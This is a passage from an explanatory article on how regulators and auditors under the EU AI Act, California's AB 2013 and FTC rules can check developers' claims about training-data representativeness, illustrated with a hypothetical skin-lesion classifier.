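The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for supplying the missing detail. A developer that follows one of their harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The two bodies have been drafting one standard on dataset quality and another on bias. In June 2025, the convenor of one of the working groups presented the article's requirements in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). A year later, the standards were still late. Until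 the standards are ready, each assessor has to decide what "sufficiently" means, and assessors may disagree.

### Postponed dates and old products

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the eight sensitive areas and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them, citing the late standards as one reason. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for products, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows in context.

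Many systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a developer has sold a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches the skin-lesion classifier in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without showing that its data are representative. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and these might include a classifier sold to public hospitals.

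The European Commission also has until August 2027 to specify cases in which a product law gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. It would struggle to justify replacing Article 10 for medical devices, because the Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirements for training data. Article 10 does not apply to cars for now. The Act leaves them to vehicle law, and the European Parliament and Council expect equivalent requirements to be added to that law "in due course".

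### Who has to let an assessor in

Developers in seven of the eight sensitive areas assess themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A company that sells software to rank job applicants or grade exams decides for itself whether its training data are representative enough, and records its reasons.

The exception is biometrics, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. A developer of such a system may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications the Commission issues in their place. If neither exists, the developer has to go to a notified body, so late standards would mean more outside scrutiny for biometric systems. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the notified body's job.

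AI in regulated products is checked as part of the product's usual assessment, so the notified body that assesses the skin-lesion classifier as a medical device will also check the classifier's data. Existing medical notified bodies may do this if national authorities have already examined their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start.

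### Full access to the datasets

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's powers. The body first examines the technical documentation, which must describe where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it then gets "full access" to the training, validation and test sets, through a remote connection if appropriate. It can ask for further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it.

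The notified body can demand the model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed. If the training data break the rules, the notified body refuses the certificate and explains what was wrong with the data. The developer must then retrain the model before applying again.

Once a system is on sale, the national market surveillance authority, which polices products, has the same right to the datasets. The European Commission's *Article 74* also allows it to see the source code as a last resort. This access matters most for hiring and exam software, because no outsider will have examined the data before launch. The provision has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems do not apply yet, so authorities have little to use it on.

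With full access, a notified body could draw 1,000 images at random, have a dermatologist check the skin types, and trace some of the photographs back to the hospitals, which medical device regulators don't do for training data today. But neither Article 10 nor Annex VII requires the developer to commit to a dataset in advance or keep checkpoints from training. If the developer padded the folder with images it didn't train on, the notified body could count them correctly and still be wrong about the model. It would do better to use its right to further evidence early, by asking for the training logs and a commitment to the data before it agrees to an inspection date.

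In its 2025 position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, expects assessors to have access to manufacturers' data in line with EU privacy law. It adds that assessors may need independent datasets for their own tests. For melanoma on dark skin, such a dataset would be valuable but hard to assemble.

Privacy law could also make counting harder. The amended Act lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct biases, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Under this exception, no other party may access the data, and the developer must delete them once it has corrected the bias. It is unclear how these rules fit with a notified body's full access. A developer that used the exception to label its patients by ethnicity could lawfully have deleted the labels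 before the assessor arrived. It should at least keep the totals, and a signed count from a secure enclave would be better evidence than the developer's own note.

The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Medical devices built on a company's own model are among the exceptions. The Office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records. They can also appoint independent auditors to help and order the company to retain data.

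The AI Office can also write to a company and ask for information. The company may decline to answer an informal request, but any information it gives must be correct. If the office requests the information by formal decision instead, the company has to reply, and each day of delay can cost it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

### What developers have to publish

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and these rules do not require training data to be "sufficiently representative". The developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, mainly so that copyright holders and others can protect their rights. A developer whose training text is 95% English could meet this requirement by describing that text accurately.

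The developer also has to keep technical documentation on the origin and main characteristics of the data, and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. This power to obtain documentation is the strongest power over training data that an EU regulator can use now, but it does not give access to the datasets.

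California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content, so it does not apply to the skin-lesion classifier. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes that it also covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Popular AI, a newsletter, goes through the contents of the required summary in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The developer has to disclose:

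1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the kinds of data
5. whether the data include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
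9. how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when it collected the data, and whether it still does
11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data

None of the twelve items covers how much of the data comes from any particular group, language or region. A developer could fill in all of them without revealing whether its speech data include any Welsh speakers.

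In practice the summaries are vaguer than the list suggests. In its summary, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups, and neither summary gives outsiders anything to test.

### Would longer summaries help?

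Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a more detailed list of contents still wouldn't explain why a developer included some data and left out others. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and outsiders don't know how these choose which pages to fetch. Orr cites earlier research which found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look planned, so readers can't see where the developer could have chosen differently.

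A quality filter tuned on pale skin is an example of what Orr means. A summary might mention only that the developer "removed low-quality images", but someone who knew how the developer chose the cut-off could object to it.

But an auditor who wants to test the 15% figure needs counts more than reasons, because reasons are hard to check and a developer can invent a respectable one afterwards. Counts by skin type before and after every filter would show whether some skin types were rejected more often than others, even if the developer explained nothing. Orr's point is stronger for web-scale text, where nobody has a list of what the crawler passed over, so there is no original set to count.

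Developers object that disclosure rules already go too far. xAI has sued California, arguing that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It says rivals could learn which data to collect by seeing even a partial list of its sources.

California replies that the law requires high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that public transparency is "an important governmental interest". In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He said the summaries were probably commercial speech, which has weaker protection, and found that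 xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

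Protecting trade secrets is some justification for withholding a list of suppliers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a count by group, since a rival who learns that 15% of the images show dark skin still doesn't know which hospitals supplied them. The argument is harder to dismiss for language models, because developers put a lot of work into finding the best mixture of languages and sources, and exact percentages would reveal it. A minimum, such as "at least a billion words in each of 50 languages", would reveal less and still be checkable.

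### Four powers compared

The table applies each power to the 15% claim as if the laws covered the classifier. The EU's dates for high-risk systems are December 2027 and August 2028.

| Power | Who has it | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a summary | Anyone, for generative AI in California and general-purpose models in the EU | Broad sources and rough size | The share itself, unless the developer volunteers it |
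| Ask for documents | The AI Office now, for general-purpose models; notified bodies and EU authorities later, for high-risk systems | The developer's own count, its labelling method and the images it removed | A false count |
| Query the data remotely | Notified bodies and EU authorities later, for high-risk systems | The number of images with each label, or the skin types that software detects | Wrong labels, or a better dataset put in place of the real one |
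| Inspect the data | The same bodies, and the parties to some lawsuits | The share in a random sample with freshly checked skin types | Images the developer never trained on, or left out of the folder |

An auditor with the right to inspect should still ask for the documents first, because a developer that has put its count in writing can't adjust it to match what the auditor finds.

### Audits without a regulator

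Private auditors have no general right to see training data. They see what the developer agrees to show them, so it matters how much an audit covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies with the most capable models.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At AAL-2, the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

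The proposal is not specifically about coverage claims, but its levels could be applied to one. At AAL-1 the auditor might test the classifier and read the developer's table of skin types. At AAL-2 the auditor might also read internal records of how the dataset was built and interview the staff who built it. At AAL-3 the auditor would take still less on trust, and might draw their own sample of the records. At AAL-4 the auditor would have to rule out the padded folder, which requires training logs or proofs of a kind that developers of large models can't yet supply.

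Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That would suit coverage claims, because retraining a model can make them outdated.

Two leading developers have started to give outside assessors more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These assessors publish their own findings, although both companies can redact some details and OpenAI can ask for a delay. It is unclear whether either arrangement extends to training data. The assessors mostly study dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and the inner workings of models rather than whose data the models were trained on, so a report that doesn't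 mention coverage is not an endorsement of the developer's claims about it.

State laws are moving in the same direction. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes 2026 measures in Illinois, California and Virginia. Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on publication. The audits start in 2028 and cover the company's plans for preventing catastrophes, so an auditor could approve a developer without examining its training data. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and will forbid anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Depending on how the state interprets "audit", the ban could also apply to a university researcher who tests a classifier on dark skin. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license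 auditors.

Without an audit, readers can rely only on what the developer publishes. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* took 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 documents by 12 model developers, and tested whether an outsider could check each one using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) could be checked. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the material needed to repeat it.

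A claim passed if someone could check it, whether or not it was true. Most of the claims were about how models behave, which outsiders can at least try to reproduce by querying the model. Claims about training data would probably do worse, because the evidence is a dataset that the developer keeps private. The skin-lesion developer's 15% claim is worded fairly clearly but would fail because outsiders can't access the data.

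### Who picks the auditor, and who pays?

Under the AI Act, a developer that needs a notified body can usually choose which one to hire. The developer has to declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies have to tell one another about certificates they refuse. A private audit has no such safeguards unless the contract adds them.

Letting developers choose their auditors can produce misleading results even if every auditor is honest. A developer could hire five auditors in turn and publish only the most favourable report, which works like drawing several samples in secret. A dataset with 12% dark skin would then pass for 15% about half the time. Auditors who hope for repeat business may also be lenient, and developers will learn which ones are.

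For high-risk systems under the AI Office that need outside assessment, the amended Act separates choosing the assessor from paying for it. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the developer pays. This removes the assessor's most obvious incentive to please the developer, and the public doesn't have to pay. Hospitals could arrange something similar for the classifier by jointly choosing an auditor and requiring the developer, in the purchase contract, to pay for the audit and open its data to the auditor.

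Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around. They propose a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. For a coverage audit, a rule that the developer must register each audit before the auditor draws a sample, and that the result must be published whatever it is, would provide much of the protection.

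### What a false claim can cost

In the EU, a company can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for giving a notified body or an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. Using data that break Article 10 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The first fine covers only replies to requests, so claims on a developer's website fall under the ordinary rules against misleading advertising instead.

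AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted the violations. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to enforce the disclosure rule.

Unlike a prosecutor, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company knew it was false. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and can compel the company to hand over documents. It could therefore ask the developer for the count behind the 15%, and not having one would itself be a problem for the developer.

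The FTC has brought a case over the size of a training set. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of falsely claiming to have trained on millions of faces. According to the complaint, the company had images of about 100,000 people and had used software to create variants of those images. It had also advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without adequate evidence. The settlement carried no fine, but it restricts what the company may claim about accuracy and bias, and each violation of such an order can cost more than $50,000. A skin-lesion developer that advertised 20,000 photographs and 47,000 copies as 67,000 images of dark skin would risk a similar complaint.
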